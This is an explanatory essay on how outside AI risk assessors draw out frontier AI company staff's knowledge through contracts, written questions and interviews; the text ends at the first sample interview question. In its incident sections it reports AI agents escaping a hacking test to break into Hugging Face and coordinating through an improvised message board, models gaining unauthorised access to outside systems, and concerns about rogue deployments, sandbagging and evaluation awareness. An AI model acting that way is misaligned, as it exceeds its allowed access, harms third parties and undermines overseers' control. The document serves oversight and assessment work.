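# How outside risk assessors learn what frontier AI company staff know

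## What staff know that company documents do not show

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outside assessors try to judge how dangerous these models are and how carefully the companies handle them. Much of the evidence they need is inside the companies. Some of it is in documents such as test results, logs and written policies, which a company can share or withhold. Staff also know things that no document records, such as which alarms their colleagues tend to ignore and how well people follow a safety rule in the week before a release.

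An assessor is anyone outside the company who judges its risks, whether an auditor, an evaluator, a regulator or an independent researcher. An insider is a current or former employee or contractor with first-hand knowledge of the company's work. A channel, such as an interview, a survey or a whistleblower report, is a way for an insider's knowledge to reach an assessor.

### Who assesses, and why testing models is not enough

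Several of the assessors are small research organisations. METR, in Berkeley, California, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI agents can complete without human help. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people or covertly pursue their own goals. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, builds software that lets outsiders examine how models behave and why. Others are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute tests models from several companies. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and can legally require them to provide information.

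Testing models is the established part of this work, and it does produce findings. For example, OpenAI reported that the UK institute told it on 3 August 2026 about a routine evaluation, begun on 25 July, in which models from OpenAI and another company had in some cases gone beyond the scope of the test.

Testing a model reveals little about the company that built it. Someone who uses a released model for a month does not learn who monitors the company's own experiments at the weekend, or what that person has the authority to stop. Testers may also have the wrong model, since a company can keep some systems for its own use. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls this "internal deployment" and warns that such systems may run with weaker safeguards and wider permissions than public ones. In May 2026 Apollo Research also raised the problem of evaluation awareness. A model that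 can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in the test, which undermines the result.

According to The Decoder, METR's requirements for a thorough outside investigation of misbehaving agents include interviewing staff, as well as running every model involved, reading complete transcripts and searching the training data for similar episodes.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

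In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, dates the agents' first access to the public internet to 8 July and the compromise of parts of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. OpenAI did not know about the break-in at the time. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. An internal alert at OpenAI on 19 July led to an investigation, which found evidence on 20 July that OpenAI's agents were involved. The company disclosed this publicly on 21 July. Outsiders learned more from a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security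 conference on 5 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), and then from OpenAI's report and a separate analysis by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

According to OpenAI's report, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic probing of machines on a network, inside the company's research environment on Saturday 27 June. Responders traced it to an evaluation called ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and saw that agents were using a shared software service as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked the service out, a second alert followed, and responders took the service offline. The company's cyber evaluations restarted on 7 July, a day before the agents reached the internet.

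An internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board around 26 May, along with instances of forbidden internet access. But OpenAI wrote that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the board or its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* focused on both episodes, and OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

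An outsider can now establish that there was an alert, that people looked into it, and what they decided, but not why they decided it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contains essentially no reasoning by any OpenAI employee. The on-call staff might have thought that probing was normal in a hacking test, or trusted the outer network controls to hold. Perhaps nobody had told them what happened in May, or they doubted that they had the authority to stop a colleague's run. Each explanation points to a different weakness, and a company that fixed one could leave the others in place. METR and Redwood could not have been expected to settle the question, because OpenAI defined the period in scope as 7–13 July, which began ten days after the alert (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,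 reasoning and collaboration*).

### Tacit knowledge

Sociologists and philosophers call the kind of knowledge missing from company documents "tacit knowledge". People use it in their work but have not written it down, and sometimes cannot easily state it. The idea goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who developed it in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and later summed it up in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." For example, most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but could not explain how they do it.

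Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, defined tacit knowledge more practically in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000). He counted as tacit whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot set out, or have not set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. His definition matters to an assessor because it includes things that staff have not written down but could explain if asked.

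In a later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins distinguished three kinds:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is what people could put into words and haven't, because they are keeping it to themselves, or assume that everyone knows it, or never thought to mention it.
- **Somatic** tacit knowledge lies in the body and brain. A cyclist cannot describe how to balance, though scientists might in principle work it out.
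- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a group, as the rules of a living language do, and nobody knows how to make it explicit.

Most of what an assessor wants from an AI company is probably relational knowledge, which good questions can bring out. A team's shared sense of what a normal alert looks like may be collective knowledge, which takes time among the people who have it. The line between the two is hard to draw, and Collins himself seems to have changed his view of it. In 2000 he judged that two physics laboratories with the same scientific background had exchanged no knowledge of the deepest kind, which cannot be put into words. Taber (2013), reviewing Collins's later book, read it as classing as collective the laboratory skills that are passed on only when people travel.

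The best-known evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which followed seven British laboratories that had built or were building the TEA laser, a high-pressure gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Collins interviewed members of all seven and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, including internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had exchanged staff with one.

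Secrecy was part of the trouble, but the laboratories with working lasers also did not know which details mattered. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British laboratory found impossibly hard. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device. An assessor whose only contact is a company's policy or legal team is in much the same position.

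Collins acknowledged the limits of his case, a new technique with visible apparatus that he had chosen because it suited his argument. An assessor's task is also easier than a laser builder's in one respect, because an assessor can judge whether a team responds well to alerts without being able to run the response. Collins and Robert Evans later coined the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to talk competently about a field without being able to practise it. People acquire it through long conversation with practitioners, so the assessor still needs access to staff.

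### Four kinds of missing information

For an assessor's purposes it helps to sort what is missing by what it would take to get it.

| What the assessor lacks | In the case of the 27 June alert | Channels that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts on record but secret | The alert itself, any notes the responders kept, any messages about stopping the run | Document requests, formal statements by the company, legal demands; failing those, a whistleblower |
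| Facts nobody wrote down but someone could easily state | Who was on call, whom they consulted, whether they had heard about May | Written questions, interviews |
| Skills and habits hard to put into words | How an experienced responder tells a dangerous probe from the ordinary noise of a hacking test | Working alongside staff for weeks or months |
| Private judgements | Whether anyone thought the run should stop, and felt free to say so | Confidential interviews, anonymous surveys, whistleblower reports |

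The most familiar gap is records that companies keep secret. Outsiders have to wait until the company releases them, unless the law intervenes. The public learned of the 27 June alert two months late, when OpenAI chose to publish it. Forlini noted that the company had still not disclosed the prompt it gave the agents. Alabama's attorney general had by then sent OpenAI a subpoena, Axios reported. Even with a full set of records, outsiders need to know what to look for. OpenAI acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the episode mainly as a security problem, and only later as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

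Facts that nobody wrote down take little effort to collect but are very easy to miss. Collins called one cause "mismatched salience": the person who knows does not realise that the other needs telling, and the other does not know what to ask. Some people exploit this gap deliberately. Nearly all the laser laboratories described themselves as open to visitors, but Collins found scientists who answered questions and volunteered nothing. One claimed to have always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." Collins got people to admit to the tactic only through detailed technical questioning, which suggests that an interviewer without technical knowledge would have been satisfied with their answers.

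Staff may be unable to describe their own habits, even when asked a good question. Collins's sapphire case is close to what AI evaluators do. Physicists in Moscow had reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals die away extremely slowly, and for about twenty years no Western laboratory could match their figures. Mistakes in this measurement nearly always make the result too low. When a Moscow physicist came to work in a Glasgow laboratory, his hosts saw him spend days varying the set-up by tiny amounts, when they would have accepted a repeated reading after a morning. The leader of the Glasgow team said they mainly learned patience. Similarly, each time an AI model fails a test for a dangerous ability, the tester has to decide how much longer to try before recording that it cannot do the task. A written test protocol may give a number of attempts, but an assessor would have to watch the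 team to see how hard it tries.

Staff's private judgements can end up in written records that outsiders don't know about. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced a *New York Times* report of 29 September that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months earlier to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The employees said executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to keep the releases on time. An assessor who did not know about the emails could hardly have asked for them by name, and the public learned of them because reporters saw them.

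### Three tests of a channel

No channel covers all four gaps, so assessors need to judge each one by what it can reveal, how it is biased, and what the person speaking risks by using it.

How much an assessor can learn through a channel depends on the form the knowledge takes. A subpoena can produce emails, but it can't produce a habit that no one wrote down. An anonymous survey can show that many staff distrust a test without giving the assessor any documents to check.

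Bias comes partly from who speaks and to whom. One laser laboratory let Collins see apparatus that it had kept from a visiting scientist, presumably, he thought, because he was not a competitor. The employees in the *Times* story were people whose warnings had gone unheeded; colleagues who thought the monitoring adequate had less reason to talk to a reporter. This is selection bias, in which the people heard from differ from those not heard from. Close contact also creates bias. The Glasgow physicists came to believe the Russian results within days of arriving in Moscow, before they had seen a single high reading, and kept believing them through months of failure at home. A measurement in June 1999 proved them right. An assessor who comes to trust a company's engineers in the same way may never get a comparable check on that trust.

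Speaking to outsiders takes time. One of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that requests for talks and appearances had halted his development programme for a year, and the most helpful British laboratory became less accessible as enquiries increased. For staff at an AI company, the personal risk is usually a greater burden than the lost time. The employees who described their warnings to the *Times* were not authorised to speak publicly. Where speaking can end a career, fewer insiders speak, and those who do are less likely to resemble their colleagues.

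## Confidential agreements, written questions and private reports

The simplest way to get non-public information from a company is to ask for it. Management chooses staff to send documents and answer questions in writing, and the assessor works from its own office. Staff don't risk their jobs by taking part, because the company has approved whatever they hand over, but this also means the assessor sees only what the company is willing to release. The two sides agree on the terms beforehand in a contract, which usually includes a nondisclosure agreement, a promise to keep the information secret.

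METR has described its terms in some detail. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little danger of catastrophe. In early 2026 it also ran a joint assessment of four companies.

### What the contract settles

The scope clause sets out which models, documents and dates the assessor may examine. A company wants it narrow because every extra document takes staff time and could leak. An assessor needs to be able to follow a question into material nobody thought of at the start. If the scope is narrow, the findings can be accurate but cover less than readers assume. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether the report's argument was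 coherent, but were unlikely to notice a result that Anthropic had left out.

Companies also like to decide whom the assessor may ask. Using a few official contacts keeps the answers consistent and stops engineers from disclosing more than they should. But the assessor needs to hear from the people who did the work, because official contacts may not know, for example, what an on-call engineer knew. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team exchanged messages with Anthropic staff in a shared chat channel and had to ask permission to interview other employees. Anthropic also gave METR permission to talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version of the model. Without such permission, two assessors under nondisclosure agreements with the same company can't compare notes, even if each holds half of a finding.

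The redaction right lets the company remove non-public information from the assessor's report before publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual reasons: some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An assessor can usually accept this if it is allowed to tell readers that something is missing and whether it mattered. METR does so in a redaction summary statement, a public note at the start of a report.

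These statements vary widely. Jurkovic and colleagues could write that Anthropic had removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much deeper access. Anthropic left its main conclusions about risk alone but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore know that they have to take much of the assessment's reasoning on trust.

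A veto lets a company block a whole report rather than only redact passages. Companies want one in case a review is unfair or reveals too much, but assessors need to be able to publish bad news. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, and still had a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues in October. Both were published, and the March review was critical in places. But if a company can block the reviews it dislikes, readers can conclude little from a run of favourable ones. Anthropic did let METR say publicly, throughout the March review, that the review was under way. This was a valuable concession because outsiders could have noticed if the review never appeared.

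A right to withdraw lets a company leave an assessment partway through. Companies are more willing to try something new if they can back out, and an assessor without legal powers couldn't make them stay anyway. The most important term for the evidence is whether the assessor may report that a company left. If it may not, the published report covers only companies that were content with how the assessment was going.

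Finally, the assessor takes on security duties. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) recommends many of them, including letting evaluators see only what they need and ending their access after a set time. Google supported the study, and the Royal United Services Institute published it. Companies have reason to worry about assessors' security. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both episodes as near-misses.

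However, security duties make mistakes harder to catch. In 2025 METR at first had to keep Anthropic's draft within a small team, so fewer colleagues could spot a mistake. Once access has expired, an assessor can't go back to the documents when a later event casts doubt on them.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with more generous terms, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed each company over a fixed period, 16 February to 16 March, rather than a particular model at its release, which suits the risks of internal deployment.

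The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on negotiating the agreements. Each company then gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that some companies privately told METR about incidents in which their agents had misbehaved.

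METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report of more than 300 pages, which no company had the right to approve. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information.

The private reports let METR separate approval of facts from approval of conclusions, which a veto combines. A company could withhold a fact because a competitor might use it, but it had no formal say over the conclusions METR drew from the remaining facts. However, a company could often guess which conclusion a fact would lead to.

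METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. For instance, they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

Some of that reassurance depends on what the companies told METR. METR judged that monitoring a model's written reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training might make the reasoning read well without reflecting what the model was doing. Outsiders can't watch a model being trained, so METR had to ask. It also tested models on four benchmarks without letting them reason in writing, and ran experiments on how misleading written reasoning can be. Those tests reduce the reliance on the companies' statements but don't confirm them.

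METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. The published list of participants therefore would not show whether a fifth company had started and dropped out.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned this only where it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note. The report's redaction summary statement says that, except where the text notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. That statement reflects what METR found important and doesn't establish that little is missing.

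METR's need for good relations with the companies affected smaller decisions too. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. In some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. A careful editor might cut such a claim anyway, but an assessor who hopes to be invited back has a reason to judge unflattering claims more strictly than flattering ones. A reader commenting on METR's summary thought that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

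METR stands by its conclusions, and they are hard to call lenient toward the companies. The pressure probably affected the details more than the conclusions. Readers will learn little from the report about which of the four companies monitors its agents worst.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports cover a single company but examine its argument claim by claim. The March 2026 review concerned sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. On 11 February Anthropic gave METR a draft of its report on Claude Opus 4.6, including five passages it planned to remove from the public version. METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, some of which took several rounds of messages. It sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised its report by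 3 March, and METR updated its review to match.

METR also judged the redactions. It assessed how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the balance with the public interest was reasonable, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that the safety redaction was partly about Anthropic's own operational security. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. Overall, the redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

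This review is useful because members of the public can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a trade secret or something embarrassing. But METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included other information that it had shared only in private messages. Readers can't notice such omissions because, unlike redactions, they leave no visible mark in the report.

METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had shaped its view, and used a special label for objections that Anthropic had resolved in private correspondence. Readers learn more from some of these marks than from others. METR had criticised what Anthropic's report said about an automated scan for incentives to seek power in its training environments. Anthropic explained privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that people had done a basic check of those. METR then downgraded its objection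 and published the figure. In another case, METR dropped an objection because Anthropic had explained why the new model refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research. The review doesn't include the explanation, so readers can't judge it.

Privately admitting a flaw can also make an assessor trust a company's other work less. Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at such tasks, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments.

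This sort of review leads the company to revise the document, which can make the original look better than it was. METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones after Anthropic revised its sabotage report, and listed them in an appendix so readers could see what had been wrong. For its next review, METR went further by publishing both an original and an updated version and recommending the original.

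That next review was METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. In the original version of its review, METR (2026) agreed but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of its own tests, and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating any important field. An assessor whose contract confined it to the company's documents could only have reported that Anthropic had not proved its case.

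### Written answers as evidence

Written answers are more precise than conversation. They are also dated and come from the company itself, so an assessor can hold it to the exact words. A company can go further and sign an attestation.

For its 2025 review, METR wrote an assurance checklist of ten assumptions that its assessment depended on, and asked Anthropic to say whether it could confirm each one and to explain briefly. One was that the model had not been trained or modified to silently reduce a dangerous capability. Another was that METR had enough access to get performance comparable to the best that Anthropic had seen internally. METR could publish the checklist but not the answers. It also asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, which helps because a company will be more careful with a statement that its employees can check.

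At least one answer appears to have been wrong at first. Anthropic indicated that it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the model's written reasoning. It looked further only after METR asked for details, and found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report. Whoever filled in the checklist seems to have believed the answer, and nothing in METR's account suggests that anyone lied.

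The Frontier Risk Report includes statements from the companies on a similar subject. As METR summarised them, the companies had not *intentionally* trained their models' reasoning to look legible, which would still be true if they had done so by accident.

Written answers also don't show who wrote them. A few people usually draft them, and lawyers are likely to check them before they go out. The answers may still be true, but they can easily leave out the doubts of the engineer who ran the test. METR therefore asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. It had managed only one such interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly check some answers, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much one model's training exceeded another's in effective computing power.

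A sincere answer can also be incomplete. On 30 July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the set in August while assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

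If an assessor had asked on 31 July whether there were any more incidents, Anthropic could have answered in good faith that it knew of none. The missing incident came to light because Anthropic had to gather the actual transcripts. Where the contract allows it, asking for the underlying material is better than asking for a conclusion about it, partly because the company then has to look at the material.

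### How wording lets a true answer mislead

Companies answer written questions as worded, and sometimes answer a slightly different question. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic whether any whistleblowing had occurred concerning its risk report or the documents behind it. By METR's account, Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety policy related to sabotage risks. That answer is narrower than the question. An employee who told a manager that a test was too weak, for example, might not have been alleging any non-compliance. A similar count at OpenAI might also leave out the employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring.

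Public reports can also hide how close a company is to a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic had some reason for its wording, since it thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But "less than two" covers 1.1 as well as 1.97, and an assessor would respond to those very differently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version, agreed that the risk of catastrophe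 was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The answer options can hide just as much. In the report that METR reviewed in May, Anthropic based its case mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so anyone who put the chance at 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45%.

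Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but five had first given higher answers. After Anthropic followed up, four chose the lowest option and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. It also objected to the heading above the question, which referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" and so showed staff which answer the company expected.

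The following questions show how an assessor might close these gaps.

| Loose question | True answer that misleads | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Have there been any other incidents like this? | None that we know of. | Which records did you search, for which dates and by what method? Which records might contain such an incident but have not been searched? What did you find? |
| Has there been any whistleblowing about this report? | We have received no reports of non-compliance. | Since work on the report began, how many staff have objected to it or to the tests behind it (a) through a formal channel, (b) to a manager or executive, (c) in comments on a draft? What happened in each case? Where you keep no record, please say so. |
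| Has AI doubled the speed of your research? | Not yet. | What is your central estimate of the speed-up, and what range do you consider plausible? What does each of your indicators imply, and is your estimate more likely too high or too low? |

The better questions call for a number, a list or a method rather than a yes or no. They also distinguish a company that looked and found nothing from one that didn't look. In one place in its checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm both that nobody had observed the model deliberately underperforming in tests and that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it. Without the second part, a company that never checked could truthfully say that it had observed nothing.

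Several other, looser items on the checklist asked Anthropic to confirm that there were "no known reasons" to doubt something, without specifying whose knowledge counted. In a company of thousands, the person filling in the form may not know about a problem that one team discusses every week. An assessor can ask which teams the company consulted and who drafted each answer.

Better questions take longer to answer and give lawyers more to object to, so an assessor can't ask everything this way. METR chooses by starting with the assumptions that would change its conclusions if false, which seems sensible.

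## Interviewing staff

In an interview, an assessor hears from the person who did the work and can follow up a surprising remark immediately. With written questions, the assessor has to know roughly what to ask beforehand, and several people have usually checked the answers. Still, interviewees forget things and have reasons to be careful, so what an assessor learns depends a lot on whom they interview and how.

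### Choosing people

It helps to list jobs before names. Take the alert of 27 June 2026, which OpenAI's on-call staff looked into without stopping the evaluation. An assessor would want to hear from:

- the responders who handled the alert
- whoever was running the evaluation
- the engineers who maintained the software service that the agents were misusing
- the people who built the monitoring tool, who know how often it raises false alarms
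- the team that had noticed the agents' message board in May
- the manager who could have stopped the run.

An organisation chart will identify some of them. The on-call rota is better, because it shows who was actually working that Saturday.

The quickest way to choose interviewees is to let the company nominate them. They will probably be well informed, but management can leave out anyone who complains. The selection can also be skewed without any bad intent. A manager asked to find someone to explain the monitoring will naturally send its designer, who knows how it is supposed to work but may never have been on call.

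If the assessor picks names from the rota, the company has less influence over who is interviewed, but some of the people picked will know nothing useful. The assessor can find better-informed people by asking each interviewee who else knows about the matter and who sees it differently. Without the second question, people tend to recommend colleagues they agree with.

A sensible compromise is for the assessor to pick at least one person for each job, accept the company's nominees as extras, follow up referrals, and publish how many interviewees came from each source. The contract has to allow this. METR's evidence for its 2025 review of Anthropic included interviews with "key employees", but METR couldn't add more interviews without permission.

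The number of interviews an assessor needs depends on what they want to know. Guest, Bunce and Johnson reviewed 60 interviews with women in two West African countries for *How Many Interviews Are Enough?* (2006) and found that the first twelve had produced most of the themes. This suggests that a fairly small number may be enough to learn what staff generally think of a safety rule. It doesn't help with a fact that only one person knows, such as why a particular responder let a run continue. To find facts like that, covering every job on the list matters more than the total number of interviews.

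### Who else is in the room

Companies often want a lawyer or manager to sit in on interviews. They may worry that staff will reveal trade secrets or make an offhand remark that becomes evidence in a lawsuit. But an employee then has to criticise the company in front of its representative, and a company lawyer isn't there to protect the employee. In the United States, company lawyers who interview staff in internal investigations customarily begin by explaining that they represent only the company, a practice that grew out of the Supreme Court's 1981 *Upjohn* decision.

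A company can protect its secrets without having a minder sit in on interviews. It can tell staff beforehand which subjects are off limits, and a lawyer can wait outside in case the employee wants advice. If the company can also redact secrets from the report, it loses most of its reason to listen in. An assessor who has to accept a minder can still ask about facts and dates, but questions about whether anyone felt free to object are probably better left to an anonymous survey.

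Colleagues shouldn't sit in on each other's interviews. In *Memory Conformity* (2003), Gabbert, Memon and Allan had pairs of people watch films of the same event shot from different angles, so that each person saw details their partner couldn't. Of those who then discussed the event with their partner, 71% later reported at least one detail they had only heard about. Staff at an AI company will have discussed a serious incident for weeks before an outsider arrives. The assessor can't undo that, but can ask staff whether they saw each important detail themselves, read about it or heard it from someone.

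### Why "How do you usually do this?" gets the official version

Most people will describe the procedure when asked how they usually handle an alert. That answer is safe, and a set of steps is easier to remember than the last forty alerts. But it leaves out exceptions. If a team lets an alarm pass without investigating it once a month when a release is close, a member of that team can truthfully say what usually happens without mentioning it.

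People may also be wrong about what they do. In *Theory in Practice* (1974), Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished the theory people give when asked how they would act from the theory their actions imply. They thought people were often unaware that the two differed. So an engineer can sincerely describe a rule that the team stopped following months ago.

Crandall and Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could often tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before tests confirmed it. At first the nurses found it hard to explain how they knew. When the researchers asked them to recall particular babies they had cared for, the nurses described specific signs, including some missing from the medical literature of the time.

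### The critical decision method

The nurses' interviewers used the critical decision method, which Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor set out in *Critical Decision Method for Eliciting Knowledge* (1989). Gary Klein, a psychologist, had been studying how fire commanders make decisions under time pressure. He found that asking them directly didn't work well, and one commander said he didn't make decisions.

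The interview concerns one real incident and goes over it several times:

1. **Choose the incident.** It should be one that the person handled themselves and that was out of the ordinary, because routine cases bring back the routine description.
2. **Hear the story.** The person tells it from start to finish with few interruptions.
3. **Build a timeline.** The interviewer puts the events in order with the person's help, and looks for gaps. A jump from "the alert came in" to "we closed it two hours later" needs filling.
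4. **Mark the decision points.** These are the moments when someone else might reasonably have acted differently, even if the person didn't feel they were choosing anything.
5. **Probe each one.** What did they notice? What did they think was happening? What were they trying to achieve, and did it remind them of an earlier case?
6. **Ask what-if questions.** The interviewer changes one feature of the situation and asks what the person would have done then. A less experienced colleague's likely reaction is also worth asking about.

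A full interview takes around two hours.

The order of the questions matters. Klein and his colleagues studied 156 decision points from 26 fire commanders. They found signs that the commander had compared two options side by side at fewer than one in eight. Mostly the commanders recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually worked. If an interviewer starts by asking an on-call engineer why they chose to let a run continue rather than stop it, the engineer may well describe a comparison they never made. It is safer to start with "What did you think was going on?"

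The method is weaker when the person being interviewed has a reason to hide something. Klein wanted to learn from experts who had little reason to do so, and he often picked incidents that they had handled well. An engineer whose alert turned out to be the first sign of a break-in has much more reason to hide something. Going over the same two hours several times makes a false story harder to keep up, but it doesn't reliably expose one. The what-if answers are only predictions, and shouldn't appear in a report as facts about what the team does.

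### The cognitive interview

The cognitive interview is a technique for helping people remember more. The psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed it in the 1980s for police to use with witnesses. They listened to recordings of detectives in Florida, who typically interrupted a witness about seven and a half seconds into an answer.

In a cognitive interview, the witness does most of the talking. The interviewer explains this at the start and says that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. Before describing anything, the witness takes time to picture the original setting, including the place, what they had been doing just before, and how they felt. They then report everything that comes to mind, including fragments and details that seem trivial, without guessing. The interviewer asks follow-up questions in the order of the witness's account rather than from a checklist.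 Finally, the witness recounts the events in a different order, such as backwards from the end. In the original version, witnesses also imagined the scene from someone else's position, but many interviewers omit this step because it encourages guessing.

There is good evidence that the cognitive interview works. *The Cognitive Interview* (Memon, Meissner and Fraser, 2010) reviewed 65 experiments and found that people recalled many more correct details than in an ordinary interview. The gain was about 1.2 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology. People also made slightly more errors, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but were no more likely to make things up entirely.

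In an earlier review, Köhnken and colleagues (1999) found that 85% of details were correct with the cognitive interview and 82% without it. At those rates, if an ordinary interview yielded 40 details and a cognitive one yielded 60, the assessor would get about 51 correct details instead of 33, but also 9 wrong ones instead of 7. That is a good trade-off if the assessor can check the details against logs, but a worse one if a conclusion depends on a single detail that nobody can check.

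Most of these experiments used films or staged events and tested people soon afterwards. In one field test, detectives whom Fisher and Geiselman trained got 47% more information from real witnesses than they had before the training. But a witness to a robbery usually has only one robbery to remember, while an on-call engineer may have handled dozens of similar alerts since June and could easily merge two of them. Showing the engineer the original alert would help, but the assessor should hear the unaided account first, because people who have read a log can't easily separate what it contains from what they remember.

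### Questions about an overridden alarm

The two methods fit together well, with the cognitive interview providing the first account and the critical decision method taking it apart. Here is how an assessor might question someone who looked into an alarm and let the run go on:

1. Take a minute to think back to that day. Where were you when the alert arrived, and what else were you dealing with?
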